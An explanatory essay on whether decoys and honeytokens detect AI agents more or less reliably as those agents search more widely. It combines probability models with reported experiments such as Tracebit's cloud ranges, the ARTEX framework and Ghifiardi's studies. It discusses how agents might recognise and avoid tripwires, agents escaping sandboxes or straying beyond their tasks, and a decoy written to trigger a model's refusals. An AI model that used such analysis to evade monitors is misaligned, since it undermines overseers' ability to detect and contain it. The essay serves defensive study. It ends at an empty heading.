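# Do tripwires catch capable AI agents more or less reliably as the agents search more widely?

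## What tripwires are and what the question asks

In computer security, a tripwire is a planted resource that raises an alarm when something touches it. It may be a password that opens nothing, a spreadsheet of invented figures or a server that does no real work. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, dates the use of decoy computers to the 1980s or earlier. For most of the time since then, intruders were people or simple scripts that people had written. An intruder may now be an AI agent, which is a language model with tools that let it run commands, read the results and choose its next step, often with nobody watching.

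A capable AI agent can search far more of a computer network than a person would, and each extra item it opens is another chance to trigger a tripwire. But a model good enough to search that widely may also be good enough to recognize a tripwire as suspicious and avoid it. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how the tripwire works and what "reliably" means.

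### A cloud account with six fakes

Suppose a company rents computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its account holds about 300 resources: storage buckets (roughly, shared folders on Amazon's machines), databases, small programs that run on demand, documents, passwords and access keys. An access key is a long string that a program presents instead of a username and password. Six of these resources are fakes that the security staff planted: a database server with no real data, two buckets whose names suggest old customer backups, a budget document, and two access keys that don't give access to anything. Zeltser's practical guide, *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, suggests putting such keys in places such as the settings of a program that never uses them, or a bucket's readme file that lists them as "admin" credentials.

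All six are decoys, fake resources made to look real. The database server is a honeypot, the usual term for a decoy system or service with no legitimate use. The document and the keys are honeytokens, decoy data that someone monitors for access or use. Many people call honeytokens canaries, but usage varies. Bridges and colleagues apply "canaries" to honeypots meant to expose a break-in early, and the US government's catalogue of security controls has changed the title of its entry from "Honeypots" to "Decoys", according to Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*.

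The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on decoys in September 2026. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using*, the agency defines a "breadcrumb" as a hint, such as a saved connection, that steers an intruder towards a decoy, and a "tripwire" as any decoy or breadcrumb set to raise an alarm when touched. A fake key that nobody monitors is therefore a decoy but not a tripwire.

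AI researchers also use "honeypot" to mean a test scenario that tempts a model to misbehave. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind paper on generating such scenarios inside real software projects, defines them as realistic opportunities to pursue a misaligned goal, meaning one the model's developers did not intend.

A decoy is useful because normally nobody touches it. Suppose staff and their programs open the company's real customer bucket 10,000 times a day, and an intruder with a stolen password opens it once. The log now has 10,001 nearly identical lines, because the intruder's password is valid and the command is an ordinary one. Bridges and colleagues describe a general problem with network logs, which is that a single entry often holds too little information to judge, and piecing many together takes slow, expert work. Zorz reports that CISA starts from the same problem, since many organisations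 cannot detect intruders who use legitimate credentials and the administrative tools already on the machine. If the intruder opens one of the fake buckets instead, the log for that bucket has one line, which is worth investigating immediately because nobody's job requires opening that bucket.

The argument holds only if tripwires are put in places that permitted work does not reach, and such places are hard to find. Zeltser warns that decoy web links produce the most false alarms of any type, because people click on links and automated programs that index documents fetch every address they meet. AI agents can also trigger false alarms while doing permitted work. If the company asks an agent to make an inventory of all 300 resources, opening the fake buckets is part of the job, so the alarm is only evidence that the agent was thorough.

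### Opening a decoy and using what is in it

A read trigger fires when someone opens the decoy, while a use trigger fires only when someone tries to use what the decoy contains. In Zeltser's guide, for example, a decoy Word document raises the alarm when somebody opens it, but a decoy AWS key does nothing until somebody presents it to AWS. More generally, *Honeysweeper* (Msaad, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2023) explains that a honeytoken ties its notification to some action, which may be a read, a write or a query.

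An agent that has got into the example account asks for a list of everything there and gets back 300 names, six of them fake. This may well trigger no alarm, since the agent has neither opened nor used a decoy. It then opens the budget document, which sets off a read trigger. Next it opens a settings file and finds one of the fake keys, which raises no alarm until the agent tries to use it.

If the agent suspects the decoys from their names alone, it can avoid all six, and neither kind of trigger fires. If it becomes suspicious only when it reads the budget document, the read trigger has already fired and the agent can't undo the alarm. But an agent that becomes suspicious after reading the key can still avoid the use trigger by not using the key. So an experiment showing that a model can tell fake keys from real ones after studying both counts against use triggers, but has much less bearing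 on read triggers.

A read trigger detects only the kinds of reading that its makers thought to monitor. Msaad and colleagues built a tool that identified 14 of the 20 honeytoken types offered by the most popular open-source service without setting off an alarm. An agent may also recognise a trap without avoiding it. Recognition here means judging that a resource is or may be fake, and avoidance means leaving it alone because of that judgement. In *AutoHoney*'s tests, some models suspected a trap and took the chance anyway.

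Read triggers give the earlier warning but are easier to set off by accident. A curious colleague or an indexing program will open a stray document, but few people doing their jobs will try an access key they found in one.

### Attackers' agents and a company's own

The agent in the account may belong to an outside attacker who has set it to break in and steal. It is then not authorized to use anything in the account, so a touch on any decoy is a true alarm. Security vendors mostly test this setting. For instance, Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that all 59 runs of an AI attack framework in AWS touched a canary, though Tracebit sells canaries and so has an interest in the result.

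The agent may instead be the company's own, with valid credentials and a legitimate task from which it strays. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, points out that this can happen without malice from the employee who started the agent. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, gives the example of OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Such agents can also do more damage than they could a year or two ago because their owners give them more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that Claude models now routinely have enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that a year earlier the company would have rejected outright giving them such access.

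O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, built a test around this second setting. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. They give a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and place something that would help just outside it. An agent that leaves the sandbox to fetch it may only be trying to finish the task, without any harmful aim.

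A company can inspect what goes into the model behind its own agents, but not the model behind an attacker's. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) uses this access, and Pogorelec (2026) describes the mechanism in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes*. After each command, the agent's software sends the result back to the model as part of a new prompt. A filter scans that prompt for the honeytoken's text and, if it finds it, blocks the request before it reaches the model. This is an unusually strict read trigger. When it works as designed, the model never sees the decoy's contents, so it cannot recognise the decoy from them. But each organisation's filter covers only that organisation's traffic, so it does not help against an outsider's agent. A fake credential that raises an alert when used works against both the organisation's own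 agents and an outsider's.

### What counts as searching widely

Search breadth is the number of distinct resources an agent examines or tries during a task. An agent that lists the names of 300 resources but opens only ten has a breadth of ten. If it opens one of those ten another fifty times, its breadth is still ten.

A longer run or a larger number of agents does not necessarily make a search broader. An agent may spend eight hours repairing a single database, while a short script can open all 300 resources in the account in about a minute. Ten agents that open thirty resources each will cover all 300 if they divide the account between them, but only thirty if they all open the same ones.

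Capability is the hardest factor to separate from breadth of search. A more capable agent, one that succeeds at harder tasks, may search more widely because it can stay on task for longer. It may also search less. If it can work out from one configuration file where the customer data is, it may open only four resources and none of the six decoys. So a finding that newer models hit more or fewer decoys does not by itself show the effect of wider search. Isolating that effect requires varying breadth while keeping the model fixed, or at least recording how many resources the agent examined in each run.

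### What counts as reliable

The most obvious measure is the hit rate, which is how often the tripwire fires in runs that contain the conduct it is meant to catch. Suppose the company tests its own agent 100 times, the agent leaves its task in 40 runs, and the tripwire fires in 30 of those 40. The hit rate is 75%, not 30%, because there was nothing to catch in the 60 runs where the agent behaved. With an outside attacker's agent, every run is an attack, so the hit rate is the share of all runs in which the tripwire fires.

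A tripwire can have a perfect hit rate and still be useless if it fires too late. Lead time is the time between the first alarm and the agent's first harmful action. If the alarm fires at minute five and the agent begins copying customer data at minute twelve, the lead time is seven minutes. If the copying comes first, the lead time is negative. Security teams more often quote the mean time to detection, which is measured from the start of the intrusion. *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies* (gHale, 2026) lists a reduction in it among the advantages that CISA expects from decoys. But fast detection doesn't guarantee a positive lead time, because an agent detected after one minute may have done its damage in the first thirty seconds.

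Delays in delivering alerts also reduce the warning time. Alerts from the decoy AWS keys that Zeltser recommends can reach their owner 2 to 30 minutes after the attacker acts, because they pass through Amazon's activity logs first. In the example, a ten-minute delay would make the alert arrive three minutes after the seven minutes of warning had run out. A filter that blocks the agent immediately needs far less warning than a person who has to read an email.

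The last measure is false alarms, which are alerts that an agent or a person sets off while doing permitted work. Decoys are useful only if false alarms are rare. If an indexing program opens a fake bucket every night, the staff will learn to ignore alerts from that bucket, even when a thief sets them off.

One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. Using sixty decoys instead of six would probably raise the hit rate, but it would also put more decoys where legitimate work could trigger them. A fast agent that searches the whole account may be almost certain to set off an alarm but leave defenders only seconds to respond. When a company's own agent needs to search broadly for its task, searching more widely causes more false alarms.

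### Two effects that pull against each other

Attackers usually have imperfect knowledge of the system they have broken into, as Zeltser (2026) notes, citing the security researcher David Bianco. Wider search may therefore help the defender, because an agent that does not know where the valuable data is has to look for it, and the more resources it opens, the more likely it is to open a decoy. An agent that opens all 300 resources will open the six decoys and fire any read triggers on them, however capable it is. Cisco Talos' *ai powered honeypots turning the tables on malicious ai agents* adds that AI-driven attacks often put speed ahead of stealth, which makes them easy to fool.

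The opposing argument is that a wider search helps the defender only if the agent opens things indiscriminately. An agent that can recognise the six fakes from their names and surroundings can open all 294 real resources without raising an alarm. Searching widely may even help it, since every real bucket it reads shows it more of what real buckets look like. Its judgements about the six fakes are also not independent, because defenders often make decoys from the same template, and whatever gives one away may give away the rest. Bridges and colleagues cite a study that found more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet using twenty signatures, each matching a default response of some open-source honeypot.

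How reliably an agent must recognize decoys depends on how alike they are. If the six decoys are unlike one another, an agent that spots five and opens everything else still sets off the sixth, so a thorough searcher must recognize nearly every decoy. If all six share one flaw, the agent only has to recognize that flaw once to avoid them all.

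## What probability theory says about wider search

A short formula combines the effects of wider search and better recognition. Its assumptions often fail in real searches, but it shows how good an agent's recognition must be before a wide search becomes safer than a narrow one.

### From one look to many

Suppose the company's account has grown from 300 resources to 360 and still holds the same six decoys. The share of resources that are decoys, d, is then 6/360, or 1/60. An agent that opens one resource at random has a probability d of opening a decoy.

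Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, also assume that an agent leaking one of several credentials picks it at random. If m real credentials and k fakes are in view, the agent picks a fake with probability k/(m + k). They multiply this by the chance that the detector notices. They call the result "a simple modeling assumption, not a security theorem", because it fails if anything in the surroundings shows which credential is real.

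Now let the agent make b looks, each independent of the others. One look misses the decoys with probability 1 − d, and all b looks miss them with probability (1 − d)^b. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − d)^b.

With d = 1/60, this comes to about 29% at 20 looks, 64% at 60 and 92% at 150.

Next, suppose the agent recognises a share r of the decoys before touching them and always leaves those alone. Each look now sets off an alarm with probability d(1 − r), and the hit rate becomes

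1 − (1 − d(1 − r))^b.

| Looks (b) | No recognition (r = 0) | r = 50% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | 15% | 3% |
| 60 | 64% | 39% | 10% |
| 150 | 92% | 71% | 22% |

Strictly speaking, r measures avoidance, so a decoy that the agent suspects but opens anyway does not count towards it.

What counts as a look depends on the trigger. If an agent reads 150 files and tries two of the keys it finds, it has made 150 looks for read triggers but only two for use triggers. The value of d also changes, because for a use trigger it is the share of fakes among the keys.

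The looks are not independent either, because an agent rarely opens the same file twice by chance. If it opens 150 different resources out of the 360, the hit rate is 96% rather than 92%. At 20 looks, the difference is too small to matter.

### How much recognition cancels a wider search

An agent that makes 20 looks and recognises no tripwires has a hit rate of 29%. If a second agent makes 150 looks and recognises a share r of the tripwires, how large must r be for its hit rate to be no higher?

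When d is small, (1 − d(1 − r))^b is very close to e^(−bd(1 − r)), so for a given d the hit rate depends almost entirely on b(1 − r). The two agents have the same hit rate when 150(1 − r) = 20, which gives r = 1 − 20/150, or about 87%. The exact formula gives nearly the same answer. The wider search produces more alarms when r is below this threshold and fewer when r is above it. Since d cancels out, the threshold is about the same whether one resource in 60 is a decoy or one in 500.

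If the narrower agent recognises half the decoys it meets, an agent that searches 7.5 times as widely must recognise about 93% to trigger no more of them on average, because its miss rate has to fall by the same factor as its breadth rises. The share of decoys an agent misses is therefore a more useful measure than the share it spots. Going from 50% recognition to 80% divides the miss rate by only 2.5, so a threefold increase in breadth more than cancels the improvement. Going from 90% to 99% divides it by ten.

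### One run cannot become less caught

An agent can't undo an alarm by looking further, so within a single run, the chance that it has set one off by look 150 is at least as high as the chance by look 20. This is true even if the looks are not independent, the decoys are badly made or the agent learns as it goes, as long as the agent can't erase the alarm.

An agent that gets better at avoiding decoys during the run can flatten the curve but cannot make it fall. Suppose it recognises no decoys in its first 20 looks, then learns what they look like and avoids 90% of them. Its chance of having hit a decoy is 29% by look 20 and 42% by look 150. If it had avoided 90% of them from the start, its chance by look 150 would have been 22%.

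So a hit rate that falls as search widens must come from a comparison between agents, or from something an agent learned before its first risky touch. For example, a newer model that makes 150 looks and recognizes 90% of tripwires has a hit rate of 22%, while an older model that makes 20 looks and recognizes none has a hit rate of 29%. Wider search still raised the newer model's hit rate, which would have been only 3% after 20 looks. A single model's hit rate can also fall between two runs if the model starts the second with notes from the first.

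Records of real runs can suggest that tripwires become less reliable as agents search more widely, even when they don't. If the defender stops each agent at its first alarm, any run that gets past 150 looks had touched no decoy by that point, and all the early catches are among the short runs. Anyone who plots alarms against the number of resources opened will then wrongly conclude that wide searches are safe for the agent. An experimenter can avoid this mistake by comparing runs by how far the agents were free to search, or by letting each run continue after the alarm.

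### Measuring how well a decoy blends in

The formula treats r as a given number. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) offers a way to define it, using fake passwords as the decoys. Websites usually store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that a thief can often reverse by trying many guesses. Juels and Rivest propose storing k hashes for every account, one of the real password and k − 1 of fakes, which they call honeywords. A separate, well-protected server records which one is real. A thief who steals and reverses the hashes has k candidates for each account, and logging in with a honeyword raises an alarm.

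A method of making honeywords is "ε-flat" if ε is the best chance any attacker has of picking the real password in one guess. With 20 candidates that all look equally likely, ε is 1/20. A thief who tries one of them has at most a 5% chance of getting in and at least a 95% chance of setting off the alarm, because every candidate except the real password triggers it. This result holds only if the thief hasn't broken into the second server and isn't watching the site as users choose new passwords.

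A single attempt is so risky for the password thief because 19 out of 20 candidates in this scheme are decoys, compared with one resource in 60 in the cloud account. Repetition still matters when the honeywords are poor. Juels and Rivest note that even a 25% chance of catching each attempt might be enough to reveal that someone is exploiting a stolen file on a large scale. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in ten is 94%.

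The harder requirement is that the fakes look as likely as the real password. Juels and Rivest show that the attacker's best choice is the candidate x with the highest ratio U(x)/G(x), where U(x) is the probability that the user would choose x and G(x) is the probability that the generator would produce it. Flatness therefore depends on what the attacker knows about U and G. For example, a password containing the name of the user's dog stands out only to an attacker who knows the name. *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword* (2023) assumes the worst case, an attacker who knows fully how users choose passwords and how the generator works, and extends the flatness measure to several guesses.

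Real generators fall well short of this ideal. In *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2024) studied attackers who know the same users' passwords from other sites. They found that when people choose their own passwords, existing methods cannot get both false alarms and missed thefts close to the ideal. By analogy, decoys that are flat against one AI model may not be flat against a newer model that knows more about what real cloud accounts contain.

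The attacker can also choose the order in which it searches, and the simple formula ignores this. In *Bernoulli Honeywords*, Wang and Reiter (2022) make each possible password a honeyword with a fixed probability p. Someone who has not stolen the password file and makes ℓ wrong guesses then hits a honeyword with probability 1 − (1 − p)^ℓ. This is the hit-rate formula again, but here a hit is a false alarm. For a thief who has the file, they assume the worst case, in which he enters the accounts that are safest for him first.

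In the simulation with the weakest passwords, which covered 64,651 accounts, the thief also had personal details about the users. The chance of detection reached 50% only after he had entered about 20% of the accounts, but it was practically certain by 26%. With two sets of stronger passwords, he was almost always detected at the first account. An AI agent that opens the least suspicious resources first would probably follow a pattern similar to the weak-password case, setting off few alarms for a long time and then many as it runs out of safe choices. A test that stops early would make such an agent look better at avoiding decoys than it is.

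### When all the decoys share one flaw

An average recognition rate of 90% can arise in two different ways. In the first, every agent has a 90% chance of recognising each decoy, independently of the other decoys. In the second, all the decoys share a flaw. Nine agents in ten know about the flaw and avoid every decoy, while the tenth recognises none.

At 20 looks, the hit rate is about 3% whether recognition is independent or the flaw is shared, so the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart. At 150 looks, it is 22% with independent recognition and 9% with a shared flaw. If the account is ten times as large, with the same share of decoys, and the agents make 1,500 looks, the rates are 92% and 10%. The shared-flaw rate can never exceed 10%, because nine agents in ten will not touch a decoy however long they search.

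If c is the share of agents that know the flaw, and the rest recognise nothing, the hit rate is

(1 − c)(1 − (1 − d)^b),

and its ceiling is 1 − c. Less extreme differences between agents also lower the hit rate for a given average r. A poor recogniser may touch five decoys in one run, but the run counts as caught only once, so its extra touches do not make up for the runs in which a good recogniser touches none.

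Models of attacks on company networks divide attackers in this way. *Catch Me if You Can* (2023) studies where to put honeypots in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. Its "competent" attacker detects every honeypot, and its "simple" attacker takes a shortest route to the administrator's account. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) mixes the two types. A fraction φ of its attackers are competent, so at most 1 − φ of all attackers can touch a honeypot. Both works assume that competent attackers exist and do not measure how common they are.

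That share could change quickly. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that one attack agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included known clues, and in 19% without them. Agents running the same model with the same prompt know the same clues, so a thousand copies may behave much more like one attacker than like a thousand different people.

Using varied decoys raises the ceiling on the share of agents that can be caught. Suppose a company uses two decoy designs, each with a flaw that half of all agents know. If knowing one flaw makes an agent no more likely to know the other, only a quarter of agents can avoid every decoy, so the ceiling is 75% rather than the 50% it would be with one design. An agent that knows only one of the flaws can still open the other design's decoys, though it has to search longer to meet one because fewer of the decoys can catch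 it.

### When suspicion is worth acting on

So far the agent's only mistake has been failing to recognize a decoy. A real agent will also suspect some genuine resources and lose the use of those it avoids. *Optimally Blending Honeypots into Production Networks* (2024) allows for this by giving each computer, real or fake, its own probability that the attacker will avoid it as a suspected honeypot.

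Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, ask when an attacker should act on its suspicion. They use a signalling game, in which one player knows something the other does not and sends a message about it. Here the defender knows whether a system is real or a honeypot and decides whether to make it look busy or idle. Real systems are usually busy and honeypots idle, so a honeypot that looks busy is a deception. The attacker sees whether the system looks busy or idle and may also see a sign of fakery, which appears with probability β if the defender has disguised the system and α if not. The attacker then attacks or withdraws.

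Pawlick and colleagues work out the game's equilibria, the pairs of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. These depend heavily on how common honeypots are. In their worked example, the attacker notices 90% of disguises but also gets a false warning on 30% of undisguised systems. If fewer than about 19% of systems are honeypots, it attacks every system, even after a warning. Between 19% and 67%, the warnings affect its choice, and above 67% it attacks none.

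In the company's account, 6 of the 360 resources are decoys, which is fewer than 2%. An agent with the same detector would flag about five of the decoys and about 106 of the 354 real resources. More than 95% of its warnings would be wrong, and if it avoided everything it flagged, it would give up about 30% of the real resources. With the payoffs in the example, the agent should act on its warnings only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 2% of real resources.

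This is a strong argument against assuming that an agent will avoid the decoys it recognizes. A model that detects 90% of decoys in a test where half the items are fake may sensibly ignore the same suspicions in an account where fakes are rare. But the argument depends on how much the attacker loses when an alarm goes off. An agent that loses everything at the first alarm should be far more cautious than the one in the example. The game also covers only a single decision about a single system, in which both sides know the share of honeypots and the detector's error rates. An intruder in an unfamiliar account would have to guess at those.

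In their model, surprisingly, the defender is sometimes better off when the attacker is better at detecting deception. With 10% honeypots, an attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything, including all the real systems. An attacker follows a more accurate detector, so it holds back more often and spares some real systems too. In Pawlick and Zhu's earlier *Deception by Design* (2015), an attacker who cannot detect honeypots at all withdraws from the whole network once honeypots make up more than about 40% of it. A hit rate doesn't measure this benefit, because it counts only the attacks that go ahead.

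### How far a careful agent would search

An agent can also choose how widely to search. Lidbetter and Lin (2019), in *A Search Game on a Hypergraph with Booby Traps*, analyse a searcher who faces n boxes, k of them booby-trapped. The searcher knows k but cannot tell which boxes are trapped. It decides how many boxes to open, then keeps everything inside them if none is trapped and gets nothing otherwise.

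When n boxes are worth the same and k of them contain traps, the number to open for the highest average haul is provably (n − k)/(k + 1), rounded up. With 360 boxes and six traps, that is 51. A searcher that opens 51 boxes at random hits a trap about 60% of the time, and its average haul, counting failures as zero, is about 20 boxes. Opening only 20 gives an average of 14, and opening 150 gives fewer than six. So even a searcher that opens the best number of boxes accepts a large risk. When there are many boxes, its chance of hitting a trap is about 50% with one trap and rises towards 63% as the number of traps grows.

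Suppose the searcher can recognize five of the six traps and knows that one remains. If it still opens 51 boxes, its risk falls from 60% to 14%. But with one trap among 355 boxes, the theorem gives 177 as the best number to open, which brings the risk back up to 50%. The alarm then goes off almost as often as it did before the searcher could recognize traps, so a defender who watched only the hit rate would barely notice a change, even though the average haul has risen from about 20 boxes to nearly 90.

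These numbers depend heavily on the payoff being all-or-nothing. A thief who has already copied 50 files usually keeps them when the alarm goes off, and so has less reason to stop. An agent that does not care about detection has no reason to stop at all. The trapped boxes also contain real rewards, unlike decoys such as fake buckets, which contain nothing worth having.

Few agents open resources at random, and a decoy that is not on an agent's route will not catch it. The d in the formula should therefore be the share of decoys among the things that this agent, with this goal, would open. If that share is zero, the hit rate is also zero. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) reports an agent that found a real key and never requested a decoy. The simple attacker in *Catch Me if You Can* also searches selectively, so only honeypots on its shortest routes can stop it. Choosing the best places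 for them is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every large network.

Lidbetter and Lin (2024), in *A Booby Trap Game*, extend their analysis to networks in which the attacker must take one connected piece, and again keeps it only if it contains no trap. In a network with a hub, ten equal branches and a single trap, the attacker can take 25% of the network on average if the defender places the trap completely at random. Under their formula for such networks, the defender puts the trap at the hub about 62% of the time and at a random point otherwise, which limits the attacker to an average of less than 10%. The hub is a good place for the trap because an attacker who avoids it can take only one branch.

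In a cloud account, the equivalent of a hub might be a settings file on every route to the valuable data. An agent that must open that file will come across a decoy inside it whether it goes on to open ten resources or three hundred. How widely the agent searches then hardly matters, and whether it is caught depends on whether it recognises the decoy in time to leave it alone.

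## Experiments with attacking agents that were not warned

Several groups have put AI attackers into systems containing decoys, without telling them about the decoys, and recorded what the agents touched. In most of these experiments, nearly every attack set off an alarm. The clearest exception is a small model that went straight to a real key and never requested a decoy. The difference seems to depend less on the models than on where the decoys were and how much the agents had to look for.

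### The first results, from 2025

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 techniques for defending computers against AI agents, including honeytokens designed to attract language models and traps that send an agent round in loops. The techniques protected all 11 of the capture-the-flag machines they were tested on, which are deliberately vulnerable computers on which people practise hacking. This shows that the techniques can stop attacks, but not how reliably they detect them, because a loop that wastes an agent's time can protect a machine without raising an alarm.

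*Perry* (2025) came closer to measuring how often an attacker touches decoys. Its attacker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sent about 90% of its commands to decoys when they were present. It stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of ten with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Because it usually failed even on the undefended network, the results are also weak evidence about how a competent attacker would fare.

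### Ten models in one cloud account

In June 2026, the canary vendor Tracebit ran a much larger experiment, with 951 attack runs by ten leading models in a live AWS cyber range, a realistic cloud account built to be attacked. *AI Agents vs. Canaries* reports that the agents took 14 minutes on average to reach admin, which means full control of the account. In 95.9% of those runs, a canary triggered an alert before the attack succeeded, a median of eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

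The 95.9% covers only runs in which the agent reached admin, not all 951 runs. Tracebit states this explicitly in a later announcement, and Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, uses the same sentence but further down the page calls them "compromising runs". Any other reading makes little sense, because a warning cannot come before a critical action that the agent never takes. In July, even the five strongest of the ten models reached admin in only 57% of runs without decoys, so the 95.9% probably rests on far fewer than 951 runs. Some of the attackers in the benchmark were also warned, since agents in one experiment were told that deception might be present.

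The 95.9% figure therefore differs from the hit rate over all runs, which could be higher or lower. It leaves out any agent that touched a canary and then failed, and any that stole some data without reaching admin or touching a canary. It is also stricter in one respect, because it counts an alarm after the first critical action as a miss.

The median time to first touch was under two minutes, according to the announcement. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes the 14 minutes as the time the top models took to reach a critical action, while the webinar pages describe it as the time to reach admin. The 14 minutes is an average and the eight minutes is a median, so subtracting one from the other does not give the time of the first alarm. Eight minutes is long enough for an automatic response but not always for a person to respond, and it is shorter than the delay on some alerts from decoy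 AWS keys.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), the July follow-up with the five strongest models, describes a set-up that helps explain why the agents hit canaries so often. The account holds about 300 resources and has ten deliberate, exploitable weaknesses. Each agent starts with the access keys of a low-privileged user. Its prompt tells it to act as a hired tester, explore the environment fully and do as much as it can without destroying anything, stealthily where possible. Tracebit says it puts decoys where an attacker would expect to find them, with names and contents that match the surroundings. The instruction to explore everything and the placement of decoys in obvious places both push the hit rate up.

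In the July runs, Claude Opus 4.8 evidently went to the stored secrets early, as an attacker hunting for credentials would. One of the ten attack paths consists largely of reading them. The runs with a decoy contained only one, a fake entry in Secrets Manager, the AWS service in which programs keep passwords. Its text was meant to trigger the model's own safety refusals and so halt the attack. Opus reached admin in 93% of runs without the decoy and in none with it. The text can only affect an agent that reads it, so Opus must have opened the fake entry before reaching admin in practically every run that had one. Random search cannot explain this, because an agent opening resources at random would have to open about 285 of the 300 to have a 95% chance of finding the decoy.

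Opus was also among the most capable attackers in the range, which is fairly good evidence that capability alone doesn't make a model leave a well-placed decoy unread. But this evidence is limited to the models Tracebit could test. The company couldn't test the stronger Fable in the range because its exemption from Anthropic's cyber safeguards covered only Opus, and in July it was still working out how to test OpenAI's models reliably.

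Tracebit has a strong commercial interest here, and has itself called offensive AI agents "an existential threat" to a company like its own. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but Tracebit would have found it very awkward to publish a finding that canaries no longer work. The company has been open about some problems with the range. Agents sometimes noticed that the AWS environment was fake, found access left behind by earlier agents, or completed attacks that the scoring software missed. Inherited access reduces how much an agent has to search, and an agent that knows the account is fake has less reason to fear an alarm.

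### Six models running the same attack framework

ARTEX is an open-source framework in which several AI agents carry out an attack together. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARTEX came out in July 2026 and that attackers were using it in real intrusions by late August. Its author withdrew it in October, but modified copies still circulate. In November, Tracebit ran one of these copies in its AWS range with six models.

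| Model | Median time to first canary touch | Runs that reached an objective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 |

All 59 runs touched a canary. If the runs are treated as a random sample, this result is compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 94%. For any one model, ten hits in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

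Besides the canaries, Tracebit had added nine other traps to the account, designed to waste the agents' time or draw them away from real targets. One was a fake security report that listed genuinely vulnerable resources and called them honeypots, so the agents could find a document about honeypots even though nobody had warned them. Tracebit compared these runs with 60 in an account without any canaries or traps, where ARTEX reached an objective 58 times. Neither set of runs shows how often canaries alone would have caught ARTEX.

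The perfect hit rate, with 59 hits, doesn't show whether the model recognises no decoys or many of them, because an agent that searches this widely would probably hit at least one either way. ARTEX keeps a count of the assets it has tested, and one screenshot shows 248 of 349. If nine decoys were placed at random among the 349 assets, an agent with that coverage would miss all of them about once in 100,000 runs. Even if it recognised and avoided half the decoys it met, it would still set off an alarm in about 98% of runs.

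The time to the first touch is more informative. GPT-6 Astra took about three times as long as the next slowest model and eight times as long as the fastest. It may have worked more slowly, or it may have put off opening resources it suspected. A count of the resources it opened before its first touch would help to tell these apart. The delay would matter a lot in practice because, according to Tracebit, an agent takes roughly 15 to 20 minutes to compromise its range fully when there is no deception. A first alarm at 12 and a half minutes would leave only a few minutes to react, while one at a minute and a half would leave nearly all of that time.

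In the runs that reached an objective, the typical first success came between 12 and 48 minutes in, depending on the model. Tracebit had built the traps to cause delay, so these times can't be used to estimate how much lead time ordinary canaries would give a defender.

### A model that took the real key

Ghifiardi got the opposite result with a much simpler target, a mock web service holding invented records. Anyone with the right key could export the records, and the service leaked that key on a debug page, which developers use for troubleshooting. Ghifiardi planted two decoys, a fake internal interface that two public files mentioned and a backup file containing a fake key. The session would end if the agent used the fake key or made 12 requests to decoys.

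In Study 1 the attacker was a model with 9.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on local hardware. In both sessions that contained decoys, it read the real key on the debug page and exported the records in six requests and about a minute, without requesting a decoy. Those two sessions shared a random seed and used the same number of tokens, so they are closer to one observation than two. In a third session, without decoys, the model found the key but kept trying the wrong address for the export until its time ran out, so its success in the other two was partly luck.

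The model found what it needed and stopped looking, and nothing here suggests that it recognised the decoys. Study 1 shows that attackers don't always wander into decoys, but it is not evidence that capable agents avoid them.

For Study 2, Ghifiardi moved the bait to where the leak had been. The attacker, an even smaller model with 4 billion parameters, made 20 attempts under each of three conditions. It stole the records every time when the real key was still on the debug page, and never when the page was gone. When the page offered a fake key instead, the attacker also stole nothing, and in 19 of the 20 sessions it tried the fake key and the service cut it off.

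Removing the leak was therefore enough to prevent all the thefts, and the decoy added only detection. A service that only closes the debug page stops this attack but may not learn that anyone tried it. Many evaluations of decoys compare a defended system with an undefended one, so they can't separate these effects.

The experiment had only 20 sessions. If they are treated as a random sample, 19 detections are compatible with a true detection rate from about 76% to 99%, and zero thefts with a true theft rate as high as 16%. Larger models might also behave differently, because they could be more suspicious of a key left on a debug page or more thorough about trying every key they find.

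Study 3 tested an automatic response to a honeypot login. On Google Cloud, a script logged in to a honeypot from a machine that also held a valid key to the real service. The service began refusing that machine's requests within about 0.3 seconds of the login, while another client completed all 100 of its permitted requests. No AI model chose to touch the honeypot, so the study does not measure hit rates. It does show that a very short lead time can be enough to cut off a machine's access when the response is automatic, at least in a small laboratory system.

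### Why the results differ

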